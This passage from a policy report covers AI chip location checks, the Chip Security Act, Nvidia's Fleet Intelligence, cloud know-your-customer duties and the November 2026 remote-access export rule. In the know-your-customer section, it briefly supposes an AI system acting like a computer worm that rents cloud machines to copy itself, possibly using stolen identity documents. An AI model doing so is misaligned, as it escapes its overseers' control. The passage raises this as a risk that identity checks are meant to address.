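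Other attacks don't depend on speed. Someone who gained control of a third of the landmarks could shift a chip's apparent position by about 700 km. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could use it to answer for the chip from an ordinary computer in a permitted country. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores identifying each GPU by its physical peculiarities, which would be harder to copy than a key. The simplest evasion is to leave the chip disconnected. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that a chip in a crate or a warehouse can't reply, so the method wouldn't detect diversion in transit until the chip failed to arrive.

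A determined government could probably get around all this. IAPS compares the method to a spam filter, which is worth having even though skilled spammers get past it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* adds that evasion is harder at scale, because the operator of a large illegal data center would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This seems right for export controls, where a few dozen stray chips matter much less than a cluster that can train a leading model.

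### Who does the work, and who is liable

IAPS left open who should be responsible for checking locations once the chips are in use, but suggested chipmakers or government agencies such as BIS. Avellar and Grunewald would have the chipmaker write the firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip, and operate the landmarks. BIS would request checks from time to time, and the exporter or the chip's owner would start them. Avellar and Grunewald estimate the cost at less than $1 million for the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks.

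With this division, a chip could fail to show its location because the maker left a flaw in the firmware, because BIS never requested a check, or because the owner ignored the request. Only the last is the owner's fault, so an investigator would need records from all three organizations.

A failed check should then lead to a closer look. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a visit in person or a live video tour of the data center, in which an auditor tells the staff where to point the camera. But a visit can miss fraud. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators had filled a facility with non-working replica servers, with serial-number stickers, to replace equipment they had already shipped, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the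 inspection. Inspectors can guard against replicas by switching the machines on and having the chips prove their identity.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest spot checks that need no new technology. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a US embassy or similar office. Data centers already swap out broken chips, so removing a few more would not disrupt them much. But BIS would need a register of who owns which chip, and embassy staff would have to learn to recognize fakes. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, so Avellar and Grunewald want private companies to do much of the checking.

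US export law already assigns some of the liability. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a reseller sells their chips on, unless they know the reseller intends to divert them. Warning signs, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's stated needs, create a duty to ask questions, and a company can't escape this duty by telling its sales staff to avoid the subject. Foreign resellers are also liable, but arresting them usually requires extradition.

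These rules give a chipmaker a reason not to want location data. A company that never learns where its chips are can truthfully say it didn't know. That is much harder to say if its own servers have recorded that a thousand chips registered in Malaysia stopped replying in March. It is less clear whether the rules' ban on avoiding knowledge covers a company that could build a location check but decides not to.

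### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia now has a tool that could collect such records, a data center monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program on its servers that sends data about each GPU, such as its temperature, power use and errors, to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The program can't change how the machines are set up. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the service also checks that the GPU is genuine. The chip measures its own firmware and signs the result with a certificate stored on the device, and an Nvidia server compares the result with the expected values. This check doesn't work on the older Hopper generation, which includes the GH200s that trained Apertus.

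Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional way to keep data centers running smoothly, and said that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the company told Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

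Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who cosponsored a chip-tracking bill, recalls that Nvidia's representatives responded to the idea of chip tracking with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Still, the company's later conduct fits Foster's account better than it fits the association's statement.

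On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the service already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will also keep visiting customers to check that the chips are in the right place. For comparison, by May 2026 the US government had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers alone, although none had shipped.

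The announcement left out most of the information needed to judge the requirement. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no starting date and did not explain how it would establish a chip's location. Avellar and Grunewald report that the company has been developing a method based on delays in communication with its own servers, which would fit the approach described above. According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, Nvidia also did not disclose any penalty for a neocloud that refuses. The obvious penalty would be to stop supplying the neocloud, which few neoclouds could survive.

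For now, the neoclouds would be accountable to Nvidia, but nobody would hold Nvidia accountable for how well it runs the system. Nvidia could loosen the requirement when political attention fades. It also sells more chips when it finds fewer violations, so it has an incentive to overlook them.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, shows how these duties can fail, if the allegations against it are true. US authorities are investigating whether the company, which was a major Nvidia customer, smuggled restricted chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls and will cooperate, as Infobae reports.

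At a Senate hearing on December 3, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, and that some of them were now reportedly turning up in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's claim and the reports could both be accurate, because a warehouse count only establishes where the chips are that day. An inspector may also be counting convincing replicas, as in the Super Micro case.

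Regular delay checks would have done better. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a landmark in Singapore could not receive a reply from there in under 38 ms, while a chip in a local data center can reply in a few milliseconds. If a large group of chips had moved, their replies would have slowed down or stopped at about the same time. That would have been a good reason to visit, though not proof of smuggling, since Megaspeed might have changed its network provider. The checks would not have helped if the chips had stayed in Singapore and a Chinese company had rented them over the internet, which the remote-access rule of November 2026 addresses.

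What Nvidia knew is a separate compliance question. If its staff saw warning signs in Megaspeed's orders or ownership, they had a duty to ask about them before shipping more chips. The public evidence doesn't settle whether they did.

The government's conduct is also in dispute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes New York Times reporting that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On November 23, 2026, roughly a year after the handover, Commerce put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which names organizations that need a special license to receive controlled goods. Better location data would not have shortened that gap, because the agents already had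 a suspect.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would turn some of this into law. Members of Congress from both parties introduced it in May 2025. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* reported that the original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips have a way to verify their location before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on March 26, 2026. That version allows a year and requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern".

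In a draft published by the House Rules Committee, the new term includes periodic audits at the customer's site, periodic certification by an American company that all of its chips are accounted for (provided that the company keeps them under secure control), and location checks by ping, which is the delay method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Commerce Department would choose among these options and that any one would be enough. The department could therefore carry out the Act without any chip reporting its location.

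So the Act's first duty falls on the Secretary of Commerce, who must write the rule. Exporters would then have to equip their chips with whatever mechanism the rule specifies. They would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. This reporting duty would achieve little if the mechanism were weak, because a company that relies on an annual certificate from its customer will seldom have anything to report.

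Rehman objects to the word "periodic" because owners who know when auditors are coming can move the evidence first. Rehman says the visits should be random or at very short notice. Rehman admits to having no legal experience, but the Super Micro case supports the objection. The Commerce Department could probably address it by ordering surprise visits, since "periodic" doesn't rule them out.

Pings look like the best option on the list. They are the hardest to evade, and a September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that they were also the cheapest, according to Infobae's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. The cost to the government should be small in any case. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that agencies would spend about $12 million on the Act from 2026 to 2031.

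The Act is close to becoming law. Its supporters want to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reported for Bloomberg on December 4, 2026, that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it and that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last necessary approval the day before. People familiar with the talks expected the final text within days and said the Act had changed little. The White House could still lobby for changes.

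### Chips that limit their own use

If the Act passes and a ping shows that a chip is probably in Shanghai, the chip will keep working. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced processors and would make each processor verify its license before connecting.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would determine their own location and restrict their operation if they were somewhere they shouldn't be. IAPS mentions a milder version that would slow the connections between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so slower connections would make a smuggled cluster much less useful for training, though each chip could still do smaller jobs.

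*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a more ambitious design called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), which would pair an AI chip with a secure processor that can enforce rules on what the chip does. If that processor were secure enough, the chip's location would hardly matter, because regulators could trust the processor to enforce the rules anywhere. Existing chips are probably not secure enough for this. Nvidia's H100, for example, has some protection against reinstalling old firmware with known flaws, but it is likely too weak. Chipmakers might therefore have to design new chips.

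Experts disagree somewhat about how soon location checks by ping could be ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald, writing a year later, think about one year is enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also says the software version is feasible in the near term, but that versions built into tamper-resistant hardware will need more research. These estimates don't mean that self-limiting chips are imminent, and Nvidia opposes kill switches.

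The delay method is also a poor trigger for an automatic lock. Suppose a ship's anchor cuts an undersea cable, and traffic from a hospital's data center in Manila has to take a longer route. Every reply slows down, the delays measured from the landmarks no longer rule out China, and the chips lock themselves as designed, though they never left Manila. The hospital would need to know whom to contact, and whoever ran the licensing system would need staff who could examine the evidence, grant an exception and restore service quickly. The operator would also need to protect the system, since an attacker who controlled it could shut down data centers around the world.

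### Backdoors, surveillance and buyers' trust

Foreign governments worry about this power. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chips, claiming American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces the accusation, which Nvidia denies.

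Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the Act forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring "any chip security mechanisms that may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. This stops the Commerce Department from using the Act to demand a kill switch, but it doesn't stop a manufacturer from adding one or Congress from requiring one later.

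Others fear that a tracking feature would give hackers a way in. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* discusses a comparison with the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government promoted in the 1990s that let law enforcement decrypt messages. The comparison does not fit delay checks, which only require a chip to prove its identity and reply quickly, and need no access to the customer's data. But the checks would add software that accepts outside messages, and a mistake in it could affect every chip that used the same firmware. Chipmakers required to install this software should therefore also be required to keep it secure for as long as customers use the chips.

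Surveillance is a stronger objection to some versions than to others. A delay check reveals roughly where a chip is, and IAPS describes it as a way for owners to back up their own claims about location. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how heavily each GPU is used, which a neocloud might not want its supplier to know, though customers can inspect the program's source code to see what it sends. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* warns that one version of the Act raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which could mean telling the US government what kind of work a chip is doing. That would be far more intrusive than a delay check, and the case for delay checks doesn't justify it.

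Dataquest also predicts that Chinese chipmakers would advertise their products as tracking-free and win customers from Nvidia. Some buyers might prefer to be tracked, though, if it made chips easier to get. IAPS argues that location checks could reduce the need for export restrictions on whole countries. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which supplies customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new export rules were slowing business with honest customers who had already passed background checks. If promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help the company get approval, Rudometkin said, "by all means, we're going to do it".

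This is less likely to persuade a foreign government that fears losing its data centers in a dispute with Washington. The Act would not require a kill switch, but one of its cosponsors plans to propose operating licenses. A chip bought today may still be running when Congress votes on those licenses.

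## Cloud compute: duties to know customers and refuse them

A chip in Malaysia can pass every location check while a company in Shanghai uses it over the internet. Only instructions and results cross the border, and the chipmaker may never learn who the customer is. The cloud company that rents out the chip at least has a customer name. It signs a contract with each customer, sends the bills and can end the service within minutes, so it is easier to hold to a duty than almost anyone else in the supply chain. But a duty to refuse dangerous customers is of little use if the company can't recognize them, and cloud companies see less of their customers' work than one might expect.

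### What a cloud company can see

Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues interviewed six commercial compute providers in 2023 and 2024 for *Governing Through the Cloud*. Providers already collect a lot of information, mostly to bill accurately and keep the machines running.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, IP address | Yes | Often, by giving false details |
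| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, but the work runs less efficiently |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Yes, but the work runs less efficiently |
| Code, training data, the model itself | Normally not | Encryption usually hides it already |

A provider can use its billing records to estimate the most computation a customer could have done, without looking at any code. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many data centers still use, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. A customer who rents 1,000 of them for 30 days (2.6 million seconds) can therefore perform at most about 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 million = 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations,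 nearly forty times as many, so the provider can tell that this customer didn't train such a model on its machines.

It is harder to tell what the chips were doing. Training a large model tends to keep thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the outside world. Researchers used records of more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT computing cluster to train software to recognize such patterns, and it distinguished between ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. However, researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to hide anything. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

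Cloud providers usually can't see what their customers are computing. Lu (2025) explains in *Compute Monitoring* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data, and that Amazon's and Microsoft's customers can keep the keys to themselves. All three also offer *confidential computing*, in which the hardware processes data in a sealed area that even the cloud company can't look into. So a provider might know that a customer used 5,000 chips for six weeks, probably to train a model, without knowing whether the model designs vaccines or toxins.

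### Four roles for a provider

Given these limits, Heim, Fist and colleagues think cloud companies could help regulate AI roughly as banks help prevent money laundering, and they propose four roles for these companies.

A provider is a *securer* when it protects the buildings, hardware and network on which customers train and run their models. Good providers can already stop most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not a skilled, government-backed hacking group. Customers also need security of their own, because even the best-guarded data center can't protect a developer whose staff give away their passwords.

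As a *record keeper*, the provider stores information about who used which machines and when. This requires no judgment about the customer, and it is the easiest of the roles because providers keep such records anyway. After an attack like the hospital attack in the earlier example, investigators could use the records to trace the rented machines to the person who paid for them.

A *verifier* has to check actively, for example by confirming who owns a customer or comparing the customer's stated activity with its pattern of use. Suppose a developer says it is training twenty small models, which wouldn't need reporting, but all its chips have been working in step for two months. The provider could ask for an explanation, as a bank does with a suspicious transfer, and refer the case to a regulator if the explanation is unconvincing.

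An *enforcer* restricts or ends the customer's access. Providers can easily close an account or reduce the number of chips available to it, but they can't yet reliably block a particular dangerous model, because they can't tell which model is running without looking at the customer's code or data.

A provider could meet these duties while keeping its records private, disclosing them to the government only in response to a warrant or when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

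*Governing Through the Cloud* describes providers as "both intermediaries and agents". They pass on computing power that other companies' hardware makes possible, but they also set prices and choose customers. Because they make these choices, they can have duties, and someone has to supervise them. Heim, Fist and colleagues suggest spot checks and perhaps licenses for the providers themselves.

Supervision matters most where the provider and the developer are the same company, as with Google, or have close financial ties, as Amazon has with Anthropic. A cloud company has little reason to report a training run it expects to profit from. A duty to know its customers adds nothing when the company is its own customer. Inspections by a regulator and protection for whistleblowers would be more useful in these cases.

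### Know-your-customer schemes

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) recommended that the US government require cloud providers to check the identity only of customers whose use exceeds a threshold. The threshold would be set in total operations and revised as training becomes more efficient. Providers would have to gather information about these customers, look for signs of fraud, keep records, and report anyone who fits a high-risk profile that the government draws up. The government could also require providers to refuse some customers. The Commerce Department would need expert staff to run the scheme, and other countries would need to adopt similar rules.

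Egan and Heim see an advantage in controlling cloud compute rather than chips. Once a chip is in another country, nobody can take it back or dictate its use, and a buyer can combine many small shipments into a powerful cluster. A cloud customer has computing power only for as long as the provider supplies it, so a government could allow a foreign company modest access and withdraw it later. Withdrawing access works well for stopping a long training run halfway, but it helps less once the customer has finished training and downloaded the model.

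Identity checks can be superficial or thorough. A credit card and an email address prove little, and forgers can now use AI to produce convincing identity documents. Banks apply "enhanced due diligence" to risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's ultimate owners. That would be excessive for a student renting one GPU for an evening, but affordable for the few customers who can spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run.

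Egan and Heim also raise the possibility that the customer is an AI system. A model that behaved like a computer worm might try to rent machines to copy itself onto. Requiring every large customer to be a legitimate legal entity would make this harder, although a system with stolen documents and a stolen bank account might get around the requirement.

### American attempts before November 2026

In July 2023 a bill in Congress proposed to ban people in China and Macau from using export-controlled chips remotely. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because it could cost American cloud companies business and encourage Chinese developers to find computing power that the US government could not observe.

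In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule to implement President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and an earlier order from President Trump's first term. The rule would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. They would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and give the customer's name, address, source of payment and IP addresses. Critics thought the checks would do little to stop hackers and would drive customers to foreign providers. The rule also did not cover American customers, who can train dangerous models too. Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025.

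California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, also used a computing threshold, but to identify powerful models. The bill would have required extra testing and due diligence for models above the threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

The outgoing Biden administration returned to export controls in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an exception for small purchases, up to about 1,700 advanced chips per customer per year. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. That month, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned suppliers to watch for cloud companies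 that train models for firms with headquarters in China, since the models might have military-intelligence uses. This was advice, and it did not restrict most rentals to Chinese companies.

### The remote-access rule

BIS issued its rule on remote access in November 2026, and it took effect on November 19. The rule is meant to prevent anyone from getting around export restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026).

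A new section of the export regulations, § 744.24, requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows that the data center gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP (*total processing performance*, the measure of chip computing power in US export rules). These companies are based, or have an ultimate parent based, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

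To find a chip's TPP, one takes the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

So 758 H100s are just enough to exceed the limit. National Law Review (2026), which converted the limit into counts for several chips because BIS had not, gives 334 for the newer B200 and 223 for the B300. Five of Nvidia's 72-chip B200 racks would exceed the limit.

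This is a low limit by the standards of AI safety proposals. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that a developer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order. At that rate, 758 chips would take well over a decade. Apertus 1.5 was trained on 2,048 GPUs similar to the H100, nearly three times the limit.

TPP also measures how much computing a chip can do per second, not how long someone uses it. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s for three years would stay under the limit, while one that rented 800 for a week would exceed it. Under Egan and Heim's threshold, which counts total operations, the three-year rental would be far larger.

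An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between buildings. The rule adds up capacity across *linked data centers*, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The links can be purely digital. If an operator gives a Chinese company 400 H100s in Osaka and 400 in Frankfurt, and runs the two sites as one system, the total is 800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600 TPP, so the operator's chip supplier needs a license.

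The rule has two notable gaps. It controls exports, so it doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. It also excludes commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos to users, if the customer uses the computing for nothing else and someone notifies BIS. That exclusion may be sensible trade policy, but a provider normally can't see what its customers run, so it would have to rely on the customer's word.

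### How the duty passes down the chain

Suppose a data center operator in Osaka wants to buy 2,000 H100s from a server builder. The operator's customers will include a Japanese bank, a game studio, and a Singaporean company that wants 900 of the chips, or about 14.2 million TPP. The Singaporean company belongs to a group in Shenzhen.

The server builder has to find this out. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS expects the builder to obtain information about how the operator checks its own customers, including whether anyone headquartered in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. BIS looks beyond formal headquarters to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructuring or spinoffs. If the operator can't or won't provide the information, that is a warning sign, and the law presumes that the builder knows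 of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

The operator therefore has to ask the Singaporean company who owns it, even though the pressure to ask comes from a supplier. It would also have to ask if the Singaporean company were only a middleman renting the chips on to the company in Shenzhen, because the rule also covers indirect access, according to another commentary in National Law Review (2026). The company in Shenzhen doesn't have to apply for a license itself, but it must answer a list of questions before anyone will rent it the chips.

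Suppose the Singaporean company isn't among the customers at first. The builder checks the operator's records, finds nothing wrong and ships the chips. A year later the game studio goes out of business and the operator offers its chips to the company in Shenzhen. The operator now needs authorization from BIS, because the rule covers later changes of use, even by someone who wasn't a party to the original sale. The server builder had to warn the operator of this when it sold the chips, but after the sale it depends on the operator to keep checking.

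"The operator" may also be several companies. BIS recognized in the Diffusion Rule that one company may own a data center's building while others own the chips, guard the premises or manage the software. The company that deals with customers may not be the one that signed the purchase order. A careful server builder would want to know which company checks ownership and which can cut off a customer's access.

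Data centers that were already giving listed companies this much access before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a company that must buy new chips every few years. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, so an operator that objects to the threshold will probably have to apply for a license before it knows whether BIS will change the rule.

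### Nvidia's own limit

Nvidia seems to have been refusing some customers before the rule came out. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* recounts a Financial Times report that Nvidia's sales staff told cloud companies orally, during the summer of 2026, that at least 51% of their business must come from outside China. The requirement applied to future contracts worldwide. According to UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing*, CNBC reported in mid-November, citing two people familiar with private communications, that Nvidia would not sell chips to anyone who rents more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* notes that Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the earlier report when AFP asked about it.

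The limit may reflect an older export control from 2023, which BIS now interprets as covering data centers whose main user is a Chinese company. Nvidia can't rely on its test to comply with the new rule, because the test limits the share of an operator's chips rented to Chinese companies, while § 744.24 is triggered by the total amount of computing power, at 12,000,000 TPP. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and pass Nvidia's test, although this is about 65 times the amount that triggers § 744.24. An operator with 1,000 chips that rented 600 to a Chinese company would fail Nvidia's test while staying under the TPP limit.

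Even so, the company, unlike BIS, can refuse to sell to a data center without giving evidence or waiting for a license decision. It has reportedly cut the number of Asian companies that may buy its AI chips by more than half this year. It can also collect data from the machines through Fleet Intelligence, though knowing how busy a GPU is doesn't reveal who ultimately rents it.

Cloud providers have a strong financial incentive to break the rules. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that costs about $600,000 elsewhere sold for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026, so Chinese developers have good reason to pay well for remote access. A cloud provider in Singapore told the Financial Times that it struggled to find enough customers outside China and that a strictly enforced limit would hurt its business.

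### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS says the new rule partly restates existing law. In its view, the 2023 control on supplying chips "for" Chinese companies already covered chips that a Chinese company would mainly use remotely. If BIS is right, some data centers have been part of illegal arrangements for three years. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about these past deals contestable, and National Law Review compares them to discovering something that had been there unnoticed for years.

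The operators have a reasonable complaint. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside the export regulations, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale points out that BIS also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access. That makes it awkward for BIS to say now that it already had this power. BIS can answer that § 744.24 regulates the supply and use of chips, which are goods. That answer looks stronger when a company ships new chips than when an operator only changes who may log in to chips it already has.

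The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of this by extending the government's export powers to cloud access. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill and win the House vote again.

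Nvidia has warned its customers about the bill, and NDTV Profit reports that the company thinks it could increase the risk of prosecution for both buyers and sellers of chips. That seems fair, since a clear statute would leave a careless data center fewer defenses. It would also help honest operators, who would no longer have to guess whether a court will uphold the November rule.

### Splitting the work

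A customer can avoid attention by renting from several providers at once and staying below the threshold at each. Banks call this *structuring*, in which a criminal splits a large deposit into small ones that the bank doesn't have to report.

Heim, Fist and colleagues think it would be hard to evade a computing threshold when training a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the capabilities of current models. Suppose regulators set the threshold slightly above the computing power used to train today's best models. The next generation usually takes about ten times as much, so a developer would need to split the training across more than ten providers with enormous clusters, and few such providers exist. Connecting their data centers would also slow the training down. Disguising the work within one provider is expensive too, because the developer has to run the chips inefficiently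 to change the pattern of use. Even a few percent of a training budget in the tens of millions of dollars is a lot of money.

That is a good reply for a very high threshold, but not for the November rule. Many companies can rent out 700 H100s, so a Chinese developer could rent that many from each of ten unrelated operators and have 7,000 chips without any operator exceeding the limit. If the developer connected them to train one model, BIS might regard the sites as linked data centers, but the operators might not know about one another. A developer that only wants to run a finished model for its users doesn't need to connect the sites, because each can run its own copy.

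The obvious remedy is for providers to share information about customers, as the thirty cloud companies in the earlier example could do through a joint screening body. They would have to avoid revealing trade secrets or breaking antitrust law, and Egan and Heim want the US government to publish guidance on what the law allows. Sharing would help with customers who use their own names. It would help less with separate shell companies, unless the providers also traced ownership, and it would not help with computing pooled from machines that no cloud company runs.

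Even without splitting, a refused customer can try another provider. In July the Trump administration accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of using Nvidia chips through data centers in East Asia. In November CNBC reported that Moonshot had tried to get access through data centers in Europe.

### Privacy and the Constitution

Developers have good reasons to hide their work from cloud providers, some of which compete with them. A law that forced providers to read customers' code and data would put valuable secrets at risk, and the providers' own staff might steal them.

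Requiring cloud companies to examine their customers' data might also be unconstitutional in the United States. Lu analyzes two parts of the Constitution. The first, the Fourth Amendment, prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't normally restrict private companies, but a court might treat a cloud company as the government's agent if the company examined customers' data only because a law required it to. Customers who encrypt their data have a stronger claim to protection because they have deliberately tried to keep it private.

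Under the third-party doctrine in US law, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. Lu thinks this may well apply to usage records, such as how much computing power a customer used, but not to encrypted content. A provider could ask for consent in its terms of service, but a vague clause might not count as consent.

The First Amendment protects the provider's own freedom of speech, including the freedom not to speak. The government can probably require the provider to report routine facts, such as the length of a training run. Lu sees more trouble in requiring a company to give its opinion on whether a model is dangerous, or to write software that breaks its own encryption. The 2024 draft rule came close to requiring such opinions, because it required reports on models with certain dangerous capabilities without specifying how to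 determine what a model could do.

These are arguments for future lawsuits, and courts may reject some of them. But they suggest that the government can demand the information providers see most easily with the least legal risk. The November rule mostly concerns such information, namely who owns a customer and how much capacity the customer gets. Cloud companies can't use it to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one of the same size, so developers, who know what they are building, need duties too.

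Confidential computing might eventually narrow the gap. The sealed hardware that keeps the provider out could also produce a certificate showing that a customer had run a particular safety test, or had not trained on a particular set of data, without revealing anything else. A law could then require the customer to supply the certificate and the provider only to check it. As of 2024, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*, developers had not yet fully tested these techniques in commercial use.

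### The case for neutral infrastructure

One might want cloud companies to serve customers without asking what they do, as an electricity company does when it connects a factory, particularly in countries that rely on foreign providers. A government whose hospitals run on an American cloud doesn't want the provider to carry out American foreign policy. In response to the reports about Nvidia's limit, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called for a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" business environment.

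Microsoft proposed something like this in 2017, when it suggested that technology companies act as a "Digital Switzerland" and refuse to take sides in governments' cyberattacks. Five years later it helped defend Ukraine's government networks against Russia. Most people would probably approve, but it shows that a company may not keep a voluntary promise of neutrality during a war.

Cloud companies already turn away customers who break their terms of service, and laws in several places require them to report images of child sexual abuse, so they aren't neutral even in ordinary business. The electricity company has a better excuse for not asking questions because it rarely has reason to think its power will do serious harm, while a cloud company that has seen the police notice about the hospital attacker does. Whether the cloud company would be liable for the attack if it ignored the notice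 is a separate legal question.

*From Compute to Coercion* (2026) suggests making such duties stronger as the harm becomes more severe or likely, and as the provider has more knowledge, control, means, and leverage over the customer. Under this approach, a small provider that rents one GPU to a stranger might only have to keep a record of payment. A large one that supplies 50,000 chips to a single developer, and has seen signs that the developer lied about its owners, might have to suspend the service while it investigates. The paper presents these as duties that governments could impose, and does not claim that international law already places a general duty of care on private providers.

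The remaining concern from the neutrality argument is that refusals could be arbitrary. A wrongly refused developer could lose months of work, and a small company may not be able to find another supplier. Heim, Fist and colleagues want formal rules for when developers can access large-scale computing power, and an appeals process. The November rule at least has a published threshold and a license application, which BIS will consider case by case. Nvidia's sales staff reportedly communicated its limit by word of mouth, and a data center refused under that limit has no obvious place to appeal.

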